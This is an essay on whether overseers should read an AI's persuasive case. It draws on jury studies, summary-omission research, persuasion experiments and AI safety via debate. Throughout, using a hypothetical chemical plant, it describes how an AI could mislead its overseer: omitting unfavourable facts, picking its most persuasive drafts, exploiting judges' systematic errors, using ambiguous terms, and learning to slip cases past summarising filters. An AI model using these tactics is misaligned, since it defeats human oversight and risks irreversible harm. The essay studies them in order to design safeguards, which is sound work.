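Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, had more success with a package of four measures. They raised suspicion about the motive for introducing the evidence, gave a substantive reason to ignore it, asked jurors to commit to ignoring it, and asked them to advise future jurors. Mock jurors given the whole package convicted less often than those given only the standard instruction. But a lower conviction rate doesn't prove that jurors corrected by the right amount. In some of the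 experiments Wistrich and colleagues review, jurors overcorrected and treated the defendant more leniently than if they had never heard the evidence. A manager who overcorrected in the same way would reject sound plans.

### Judges who have already heard

Many courts assume that judges, unlike jurors, can ignore inadmissible information. Wistrich and colleagues tested this with 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. Each judge decided several imaginary cases alone. For each case, some judges saw a version that included inadmissible information and others saw one without it. The table gives average awards and sentences, and the share of judges who reached each decision. Where judges had to rule on whether the information was admissible, the last column includes only those who excluded it.

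| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who didn't see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to settle for $175,000 | Damages for a lost arm | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Demand for $10 million to settle | Damages for a lost arm | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Accuser's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49.1% | 20.0% |
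| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Damages for an injured arm | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts prosecutors had promised not to use | Prison sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search found | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Illegally obtained confession | Convicted of robbery | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The effect of the fraud convictions was marginally significant, and the last two differences could easily be due to chance. The average awards are also noisy, since the two groups that heard no settlement figure read almost identical cases but had averages nearly $600,000 apart. The median award changed less than the average, falling from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low offer and rising from $700,000 to $1 million after the high demand.

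Being influenced by excluded evidence isn't always a mistake. In the private talk, the plaintiff admitted never asking for the film credit at issue in the lawsuit, and judges who heard this probably reached the right answer more often. The law excludes such conversations so that people can speak freely to their lawyers, a reason that has little to do with accuracy. The settlement figures more closely resemble an AI's slanted case, because a lawyer can choose a figure for strategic reasons, and the figures still shifted the judges' own estimates.

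The judges did seem to ignore very damaging facts in two cases. In one, a police officer searched a car after smelling what might have been drugs, and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder. In the other, the defendant's confession included a detail that the police hadn't revealed. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have rules of thumb for common situations, such as an officer who claims to have smelled drugs, or may have demanded stronger proof to make up for what they knew. The researchers also note that higher courts were more likely to review these decisions than the others. But the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point effect in the search case, so the information may still have influenced the judges somewhat.

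If those explanations are right, a manager might resist an AI's case better by writing down in advance what evidence would justify approval, and by knowing that a colleague would review the decision. Neither is a reliable substitute for not reading the case, because information changes how people interpret what they see next, often without their noticing. In another experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, students who had received high scores expected to do well at a real version of the task. Similarly, a manager who has read about eleven false alarms might dismiss an odd pressure reading as a twelfth, even after resolving to ignore the AI's case.

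Material therefore has to be withheld before the decision-maker reads it. Refusing to read helps only people who can't fully discount what they have read, and the experiments suggest that even experienced professionals often can't.

### Someone has to read it first

A judge can review doubtful evidence while the jury is out of the room, but in a trial without a jury, the same judge has to rule on the evidence and then decide the case without it. Some judges in the experiment wrote that they would step aside after hearing the private talk with the lawyer, and one drew an extra tick box labelled "recuse self".

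Wistrich and colleagues propose assigning two judges to each case, one to decide it and the other to handle everything else. The judges would swap roles for the next case. This takes more work because both have to learn the case. The plant could do the same with two engineers. One would read the AI's ten pages and choose what to pass on, and the other would decide. The AI might persuade the first engineer, but that engineer couldn't approve the plan, and could at worst pass on slanted material or leave out something important, such as the pipe that two of the sensors share.

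The screener also needs to understand the material. When researchers gave judges descriptions of an expert's study, 17% said they would admit it, and whether the study was sound made no difference. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2024) also describe a "gatekeeper's dilemma". A judge who asks only whether a method is reliable may admit testimony that misapplies it. But many sciences have no clear rules for when a method applies, so a judge who asks whether it applies may find no answer. The AI's simulations could have the same fault, since even excellent software would give the wrong result if the AI mistakenly assumed that the three sensors fail independently.

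Screening can also make what gets through more persuasive. *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* (2009), a blog post about research led by N. J. Schweitzer, warns that weak expert evidence may carry more weight with jurors once a judge admits it. Steblay and colleagues similarly found that evidence significantly affected verdicts when one side challenged it and the judge allowed it. A manager might assume that the first engineer had verified everything in the filtered version, when the engineer had only removed the worst parts.

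Clear rules reduce how much the screener has to read. Wistrich and colleagues prefer them to case-by-case balancing, which encourages lawyers to show the judge material in the hope of getting it admitted. A plant could accept only drawings, test logs and code from the AI, and no written argument. An office assistant could apply most of that rule without studying the contents. The AI could still choose which logs to send, or put arguments in its code comments.

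### What courts have that an overseer lacks

A trial has an opposing side with a reason to object. Before the trial starts, the lawyers disclose their evidence to each other and can ask the judge to exclude some of it. No opponent reviews the AI's ten pages. A plant could pay an engineer, or instruct a second AI, to look for what the case leaves out, and could send that opponent a copy of everything the AI sends the manager.

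Overseers could also copy the appeals process, but it protects people less than it seems to. In 1990, when US federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials a year, appeals courts overturned only thirty verdicts because of mistakes about evidence. According to Sandberg and colleagues, appeals courts repeatedly accept telling jurors to disregard evidence as a sufficient remedy, despite the research. A plant could have a second manager review each approval without seeing the AI's argument. The review would have to happen before the change takes effect, because a bad change could cause irreversible harm, such as an explosion.

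Witnesses who lie under oath can go to prison, whereas an AI can't, although a contract could make its developer pay for false statements. Even in court, a misleading answer isn't perjury if it is true. In Bronston v. United States (1973), a businessman was asked about his own Swiss bank accounts and answered that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because it was the questioner's job to notice the evasion and press him. A manager who questions the AI about its ten pages might not notice such an evasion.

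The rough balance between courtroom advocates is the hardest thing to reproduce in AI oversight. Some clients can afford much better lawyers, but both sides have human lawyers with similar training. An engineer who argues against a more capable AI may lose even when the engineer is right. A second AI could be a better match, but the manager would then face two skilled persuaders.

Overseers have one advantage over jurors, who must decide on the evidence presented and may not investigate for themselves. A manager who doesn't read the AI's case can still inspect the pipes or postpone the decision until someone has tested the sensors.

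## What filtered summaries remove and what they lose

If the chemical plant copies the courts, one engineer will read the AI's ten pages and give the safety manager a shorter version. With a hundred proposals a week, the plant would probably assign that job to another model. Either way, the summary has to pass two tests.

A summary should pass two tests. First, the manager should decide as well from the summary as they would with the decisive information, such as a plain list of the facts that matter from the ten pages. Second, the author's slant should no longer affect the decision. If the AI had used the same simulations to write ten pages against the plan, the manager should reach the same verdict from a summary of those pages. A blank page would pass the second test but fail the first, so the worked model needed two numbers, h and q, to compare filters.

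To find what a summary has left out, a checker needs a view of what belongs in it. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in hospital summaries, separately assesses whether a sentence from the patient's records belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. It learns what belongs from earlier summaries written by clinicians. That may work for hospital stays, which often resemble each other. But a fact that is decisive for a shutdown system might never have appeared in an earlier summary.

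### Six facts out of ten

Suppose the AI finds six facts in favour of a plan and four against, but reports only the six. Before reading anything, the manager thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the plan is safe. Each fact in favour doubles those odds and each fact against halves them. An unsafe plan would do 100 times as much harm as a safe plan would do good, so the manager should approve only if the odds are better than 100 to 1.

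With all ten facts, the odds are 4 × 2⁶ ÷ 2⁴, or 16 to 1, so the manager should reject the plan. With only the six favourable facts, the odds are 256 to 1, so the manager approves it.

If vivid writing makes each of the six facts feel as if it multiplied the odds by 2.5 instead of 2, the manager ends up at almost 1,000 to 1. A neutral summary that removes every loaded word brings the odds back to 256 to 1, but it keeps the slant, so the manager still approves.

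A filter that works only from the text can't add what the author left out. If every summary had a heading for evidence against the plan, though, an empty space under it would at least remind the manager to ask for that evidence. To find the four missing facts, the filter would need access to the simulation logs and the plant's drawings.

### One failed test out of 200

Suppose instead that the AI hides nothing. Its ten pages list 200 simulated tests of the new shutdown rule, of which 199 went well. In the other, a blockage in the pipe that two of the three sensors share kept the reactor running at a dangerous pressure. A 100-word summary accurately reports that the rule passed nearly all its tests and would prevent most false alarms, but omits the failure that should have stopped the plan.

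The failure is one test in 200, so a summary that mentioned ten tests at random would have a 5% chance of including it. To choose it deliberately, the summariser has to understand reactors well enough to see that this result outweighs the rest. Giving the exact score may not help much, because 199 out of 200 sounds excellent.

A safer rule would be to copy every failed test, warning and exception in full and shorten only the rest. The plant would have to let the summary run over 100 words when there were many failures, which is also when the manager most needs to read them.

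Such losses are hard to catch afterwards because missing information leaves no words to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Their detector changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. If the summary doesn't depend on the fact, the change should make little difference. But rewording a fact without altering its meaning can also affect the result. After the researchers adjusted for this, the detector scored between 0.591 and 0.624, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

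Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models could check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each pair differing by a single error. Eight model-judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the two notes apart when the error was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or having the judge vote several times didn't fix this.

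The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. A plant that had a model check its summaries this way would still miss most omissions.

### What makes an AI's case persuasive

How much a neutral summary protects the manager depends on what made the original persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the most persuasive strategies were those that led models to make the most checkable claims. But this was a correlation, and something else about those strategies might have made them persuasive.

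In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this question by removing parts of a persuasive conversation one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

| Change to the standard conversation | Average fall in belief |
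|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Instruction to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Advance notice that the AI would try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| Instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without evidence, the model turned to stories, analogies and emotional appeals, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation instead of about 13. When instructed to inform, the model was just as persuasive as in the standard conversation and relied on evidence about as much, but made far less effort to build rapport or find common ground.

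In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. A conversation about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4.

Filtering out rhetoric does roughly what the instruction to inform did, so it may protect an overseer very little. Filtering out evidence would remove about two-thirds of the persuasive effect, but also nearly all the information the overseer wanted. Cutting the length doesn't solve the problem either. The short replies had about half as many words and two-thirds as many claims but were no less persuasive. In the contests with expert debaters, an AI held to human length still moved people by almost 10 points.

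These results don't rule out that rhetoric matters somewhat. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect. The AI was also usually arguing for the truth, so people were mostly right to change their minds in response to its evidence. A safety manager might respond just as strongly to six true facts that an AI had picked to sell an unsafe plan.

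Checking the facts and deleting false claims would probably help more than changing the tone, since some of the AI's influence in the contests with expert persuaders came from false claims. Researchers have also proposed paraphrasing an untrusted model's outputs, mainly to destroy hidden codes, but a paraphrase keeps the same selection of facts.

### How faithful model-written summaries are

A summariser can add its own slant. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that summaries by several language models changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases and overemphasised its opening in 10.12%. The models were small or old by 2026 standards and included GPT-3.5.

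Most of these changes were mild. The first version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, July 2025), gives figures for 1,000 Amazon reviews. Between 1.6% and 4.0% of the summaries, depending on the model, turned a positive review negative or the reverse. The other changes were to or from neutral.

A change in sentiment isn't always a loss. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet at length but returns it because it has too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary focuses on the faults and the return, and the researchers' classifier marked this as a shift from neutral to negative. But the return is probably what another buyer most needs to know, so the summary arguably kept the most important information.

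When summaries did change the framing sharply, they affected readers' choices. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or summaries that had drastically changed them, for example from negative to positive. Those who read the summaries would have bought the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. This result is at the upper end of the possible harm, since typical summaries change the framing much less.

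Summaries don't always slant in the same direction. With the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. But *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews made hotels sound better than the reviews did, and that the exaggeration for low-quality hotels could be almost twice the average. A manager therefore can't correct for a summariser's bias by making the same adjustment every time.

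Asking for a neutral summary made little difference. When Alessa and colleagues told one model, Llama 3 8B, not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment, it changed the sentiment of 15.2% of reviews, compared with 14.5% without the instruction. They tried 18 remedies in all, and some made other problems worse. For instance, making the model less likely to choose negative words slightly reduced changes in sentiment but more than doubled the share of summaries that relied heavily on the opening of the text.

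Framing can also distort a summary that gets its facts right. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 models, many of them now old. They counted a summary as framed if it pushed a particular interpretation, such as by assigning blame or using loaded words. One article reported a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model summarised it as a growing scandal over meat products "that contain animals", which adds alarm and leaves out the main fact.

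People framed about 53% of the political stories and 31% of the health and science stories, and many of the larger models framed a higher share of both. Other language models did most of the labelling, and experts disagreed with about a fifth of their "framed" labels, though the researchers adjusted the totals for this. Further training on the BBC summaries made a model frame stories less often, which suggests that a plant could improve its summariser by training it on good examples.

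Rewriting can make a case more persuasive even when it adds no new argument. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. AI models then produced versions of the paragraphs, which the writers could edit until they were satisfied. When AI had helped, readers who didn't know which versions involved AI rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales.

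The changes were smaller but still present when the model only had to rewrite the writer's whole paragraph. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no clear difference. Generating several drafts and using models trained on readers' ratings to pick the most faithful one cut the added extremity by 54.6%. In a follow-up with 7,996 readers, the AI versions that distorted impressions most were 2.9 points more persuasive than the human originals, while those that distorted impressions least had no clear advantage.

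AI help also made the least confident writers seem 18.3 points more confident, while those who already sounded sure gained only 2.6. If a summariser did the same to plans, the manager would lose the hedges that distinguish a doubtful case from a solid one. However, the models in this study were writing on someone's behalf, and a model that summarises for a decision-maker might keep more of the doubt.

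An extractive summary avoids rewording by using only sentences and phrases from the original. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o seven instructions, one of which was to write extractive summaries. They were looking for bias by age, gender and background, and found so little in the summaries that they didn't report how the extractive ones compared with the others. The models' summaries were more neutral in tone than the originals.

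This is encouraging for texts that are fair to begin with, since each of the originals gave arguments on both sides. An extractive summary of the AI's six facts would do less well. It can't invent a claim or make one sound more certain, but it keeps the AI's wording and selection of facts.

### Who should write the summary

The AI that wrote the case has more information about the plan than anyone, including what the case left out, but asking it for a summary gives it a second chance to argue for approval. A separate copy with no instruction to win approval might be fairer. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a model used far fewer manipulative tactics when it had no side to argue. The copy would understand the plan as well as the original did, but it might also share the original's blind spots, or any general tendency to get its work approved that the model had acquired in training.

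A weaker model is less likely to be a skilled persuader, but also less likely to notice which of 200 tests matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that weaker models acting as judges checked answers less often, and that more of the checks they did attempt were rationalisations or inventions.

A capable author could also learn to write for a weak summariser. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews because they pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews tend to resemble each other. An AI that mentioned the eleven false alarms in every section of its case might get them into the summary in the same way.

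A rival model rewarded for finding faults is the most likely to look for the four missing facts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helped by giving the judge a different way to check the answer. Most of that help came from the critic's opening statement, since adding rebuttals left the verdict unchanged on 94.1% to 99.2% of questions. So a single page from a rival might provide much of the benefit without a long argument. The rival would need to see the logs and drawings, and it would sometimes find fault with good plans.

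The plant could also ask for one summary in favour of the plan and one against, and have a third model list the points that appear in only one. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) uses a similar method on court rulings. A model compares a neutral summary with one written to suit a particular party, lists the legal points missing from the partisan summary, and scores that summary's bias from 0 to 10.

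A human summariser doesn't share the AI's training, and people may be better than models at noticing gaps. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. But people leave things out too. When Fox and colleagues used models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An engineer who reads the full case can still be wrongly persuaded by it, and can't read a hundred cases a week.

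The plant could combine these methods for a plan as risky as the new shutdown rule. A model with access to the logs would list the facts, a rival model would add what the list lacked, and an engineer would check that the manager's page covered each item. Nobody has tested this arrangement on skilled AI persuaders, and it would be too much work for routine changes to the maintenance schedule.

### Recognising an argument built to convert the reader

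A filter could also try to block manipulative arguments altogether. One objection is that a filter can't distinguish a sincere argument from one engineered to convert the reader. Over several months, an AI could hold what looks like an ordinary technical discussion with the manager, sending messages that a sincere engineer might also send, but choosing each one because it would move the manager closer to one conclusion.

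The filter could compare each message with what a sincere author would be likely to write, and flag anything unusual. But honest people sometimes change their minds in unexpected ways. If the filter blocked their messages when this happened, the only new ideas to reach readers would be those that fit its model of a sincere author.

The reply is that the filter can predict what a message will do, so it doesn't need to judge sincerity. If the AI can predict that a message will push the manager towards a mistake, an equally capable filter with the same information can predict it too. The filter can then explain the likely mistake to the manager, or give the manager's later approval less weight. If successive messages cause errors in the same direction, the pattern will become noticeable.

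For example, suppose an AI writes 12 sincere drafts of each message and sends the most persuasive one, much as researchers had a small model do in the 2025 persuasion experiments. If the persuasiveness of sincere drafts follows a bell curve, the chosen draft will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly one in 19 sincere drafts is at least that persuasive without any selection, so a single message is weak evidence that the AI is choosing drafts for persuasiveness. Five independent, unselected messages would average that high only about once in 7,000 times.

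This calculation assumes that the filter has an accurate estimate of how persuasive sincere messages on the subject usually are. If the plan is safe, sincere messages will also push the manager towards approval. The filter has less information than the AI because it receives only the draft the AI sent, not the 11 it discarded. The plant could narrow this gap by keeping the AI's drafts and test logs where the filter can read them.

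The reply also requires a filter about as capable as the author. An overseer who had such a filter and good reason to trust it could ask it directly whether the plan was safe. A weaker filter can still catch crude tricks and false statements that the logs contradict, but it may miss the arguments that a more capable AI would choose.

### An experiment that would measure both tests

No published experiment seems to have run both tests at once. *First Impressions* (2026) randomly varied which AI summaries and customer reviews people saw, including cases where the two conflicted, but whether someone likes a product has no right answer. Huijzer and Chen used a design close to the second test, changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether decisions based on the summaries changed. However, those details were people's age, gender and background, and models made the decisions.

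A company could run the missing experiment with about 40 past plans, half of which its engineers now know to be safe and half unsafe. An AI would use each plan's test results to write one case for approving it and one for rejecting it. Other engineers would then decide whether to approve the plan after reading one of five documents, chosen at random: a list of the decisive facts, either full case, or a summary of either case.

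For the first test, the company would compare how often engineers decided correctly with the summaries and with the list. For the second, it would compare approval rates between the two summaries. Suppose 60% of engineers approved a plan after reading the full case for it and 30% after reading the full case against it. If those rates were 48% and 44% with the summaries, the filter would have cut the effect of the slant from 30 percentage points to 4. The filter would still fail the first test if engineers were right 90% of the time with the list and 70% with the summaries.

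The case for approval would mention the fault in half of the unsafe plans and omit it in the other half. The company could then tell how many faults the filter had left out and how many it had never been given. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would take about 400 decisions in each, or 2,000 in all, so 100 engineers could each judge 20 plans. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same person or about the same plan tend to be similar.

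The company would have to record both whether the engineers noticed the slant and what they decided. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of tools that expose manipulation, points out that people can recognise an AI as manipulative and still follow its advice, or reject its framing without identifying the manipulation.

In tests of the filter, the AI should also know how the filter works and have many attempts at getting a misleading case through it. Once the plant started using the filter, any training on the manager's approvals would reward cases that survived summarising. A filter that had passed tests only on cases written for human readers could then stop working within a few training updates.

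## Debate between two AIs and what it assumes about the judge

The main argument against refusing to read an AI's case is that the overseer could instead read it alongside objections from an equally capable AI. An opponent that wins by exposing flaws has a strong reason to point out that two of the chemical plant's sensors share a pipe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through this kind of debate.

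### How the game works

1. Two AIs see the same question, such as whether a plan is safe.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that said the most useful true things.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping the other mislead the judge.

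Developers would train one model to play both sides, which keeps the sides equally strong. Neither side has to defend a falsehood, unlike a lawyer with a guilty client. Developers hope that lies will keep losing, so the model learns to answer honestly even without a debate. A plant could also hold a debate about a single plan before its safety manager decides.

Suppose the AI answers that the new shutdown rule is safe. Its opponent says that one fault could keep the reactor running at a dangerous pressure. The AI replies that the three sensors are independent, so a single fault can disable only one of them. The opponent says that sensors 1 and 2 both read the pressure through pipe 14. If the AI denies this, the manager can check two lines in the plant's drawings to see who is right.

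The manager has settled the dispute without reading the ten pages. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an answer is too long for the judge, the debaters could reveal only small parts of it, so debate itself can keep most of an AI's text from the overseer. But what they reveal has to be genuine. Two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin, and the drawings wouldn't settle the manager's dispute if the AI could alter them.

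A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument instead of covering them all. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell which of two professionals is making better moves but can see who wins, and that is evidence of whose moves were better. This works in a debate only if exposing one real flaw is enough to win. A judge who expected the opponent to answer every point, as in competitive debating, would reward an AI for making more points than anyone could answer.

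The judge also mustn't decide too early. In another of the paper's examples, one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might feel sure after each statement and change their mind after the next. The debate should end when neither AI expects to change the judge's mind again.

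### What perfect play could achieve

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to work out how much debate could add in principle. They replaced the judge with a program H that can do only quick checks. Alone, H can answer only questions that are quick to work out. If an AI presents an argument, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether some of the numbers on a long list add up to exactly zero. Letting an opponent reply extends H's reach further, and so does each extra round. The AI that answers yes to a question q can win if

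∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, the AI can respond in a way that still leads H to say yes. If both AIs play optimally and have enough rounds, H can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take longer than the age of the universe.

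For example, suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). It must also say how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opposing AI says which. The first AI then has to split that half in the same way. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

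The judge may need to read very little of a debate to decide it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s components can compute the answer to a yes-or-no question, a judge can decide the debate by inspecting at most log₂ s + 3 bits of it. For a billion components, that is 33 bits, not far above the 27 bits that Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer could see.

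Irving and colleagues call such results analogies, because real debaters don't have unlimited computing power or play perfectly. The theory also contains little about people. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no to any question, with the aim of finding debates that consult it as rarely as possible. If the oracle gives a wrong answer at the last step, the wrong side can win.

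### The original experiment

The 2018 paper tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with programs as both debaters and judge. When the judge saw six bright pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two players instead took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge favored the true digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

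These figures come from games in which the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. An overseer should therefore make an AI commit to its claims before it hears the objections.

Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. At the plant, a similar rule would let the opponent quote the AI's test results but not point out a test the AI never ran.

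### When lies are hard to refute

Debate protects an overseer only if lies are harder to defend than to refute, the judge correctly answers the small question on which the debate ends, and neither debater can steer the debate towards points the judge is likely to get wrong. Irving and colleagues treat the first condition as a hypothesis to test, and it could fail in several ways.

One is an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither AI can find in a reasonable time. Suppose the AI supports its plan with 1,000 calculations, one of which is wrong. The opponent may suspect that the conclusion is false, but if it has time to challenge only ten calculations, it has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one. The manager would then probably see ten challenges fail and trust the plan more. According to *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, OpenAI's early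 studies with human debaters found that dishonest debaters could win this way.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) hope to avoid the problem with a newer format called prover-estimator debate. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, so it can express doubt without locating the error. For example, if a claim depended on 1,000 calculations and each independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only 37%.

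The format works only for questions where small changes in these probabilities don't alter the final answer. In this example they would, because raising each probability to 99.99% raises the total from 37% to 90%. The format is meant to give no answer when small changes matter this much, which is safe but not very helpful. The institute's agenda lists the format as not yet tested empirically.

An AI can also win dishonestly by using ambiguous words. It might say that the sensors are "independent", meaning that they have separate wiring, and later multiply their failure rates as if nothing could make them fail together. Cross-examination guards against this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the AI from the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose whichever meaning now helps. Prover-estimator debate lacks this protection,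 though Buhl and colleagues hope that later formats will combine the two.

The plant's simulations raise a different problem if they involve chance. The AI could pick the random events so that each step looks plausible but the whole run is extremely unlikely. For example, no single toss in a sequence of twenty heads is suspicious, but the sequence comes up about once in a million tries. The opponent could show a different run with a worse ending, but a dishonest opponent could do the same to a sound plan. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

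Some true conclusions also can't be broken into small claims, because they rest on the kind of unspoken knowledge that Wei Dai's translator has. Buhl and colleagues expect the same difficulty with judgements about which research ideas are promising.

### When the debater can choose the judge's mistake

Even if the opponent finds the flaw, the manager has to recognise it. Irving and colleagues worry about false claims that the judge already believes, because people tend to evaluate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. The final question may also contain unfamiliar terms. People can sometimes check that a conclusion follows from its premises without understanding them, but nobody knows how reliably they can do this against a skilled opponent.

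A judge's random mistakes do limited damage because they don't consistently reward lying. Systematic errors, which a judge makes predictably, can be much worse. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, warns that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Winning by exploiting such errors instead of being right is called judge hacking.

Suppose the manager wrongly accepts 1% of false small claims. If these mistakes were random, a lie would succeed about once in 100 debates. But if they are predictable, and the AI can choose which of 200 small claims contains the falsehood, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that the manager would accept the false version of at least one. A dishonest opponent could use the same method to defeat a safe plan.

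*Confirmation bias* likewise warns that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate can still help people overall.

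Irving and colleagues hope that a debater could win by pointing out its opponent's attempt to manipulate the judge. They also favour short statements, because a single sentence is unlikely to take over someone's mind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a model as judge, gives some support for short statements. It describes judge hacking as the default outcome unless developers restrict the debaters, and reports that word limits prevented it. But a tight limit can leave the honest debater too little room to explain a subtle error.

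### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts with an impractically long procedure that would follow every argument and counterargument to the end and ask a person about each small question it reached. Debate is meant to reach the same answer by following only one path. If people are predictably wrong about some of the small questions, the full procedure may give the wrong answer, and even a perfect debate would then give the same wrong answer with less work.

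Irving proposes assuming that the judge isn't wrong too often, but that nobody knows where the mistakes are. In symbols,

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε

where H(x) is now a human judge's answer to a small question x, and ε is the tolerated share of errors among the questions that might come up.

The proposed repair lets the opponent overrule the judge on at most a share ε of the questions. The opponent must commit in advance to a rule that selects those questions, and it may replace the judge's answers to them with any others. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the AI can then win only if it has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

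If the case for the new shutdown rule rested on one answer about pipe 14, the opponent could overrule that answer and win. The AI would need several separate reasons, such as a drawing, an inspection and a pressure test. This requirement should reduce the share of unsafe plans that the manager approves, but it would also defeat some safe plans supported by only one good reason. In the worked model, q and h would both fall.

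The opponent's rule would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of the opponent instead. The judge's helpers would ask the copy whether it objects to each question, resetting it every time so that it can't adapt. They would also test it on sample questions to check that it doesn't object too often. The copy would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

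The value of ε also depends on which questions are counted. A manager might correctly answer 99% of the questions that come up in ordinary work, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate to the other 1%. Developers could instead count the questions that debates end with, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone could set ε, since many questions have no known right answer to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from teams of experts with more time, and use those to estimate the error rate. Otherwise they could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second method sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

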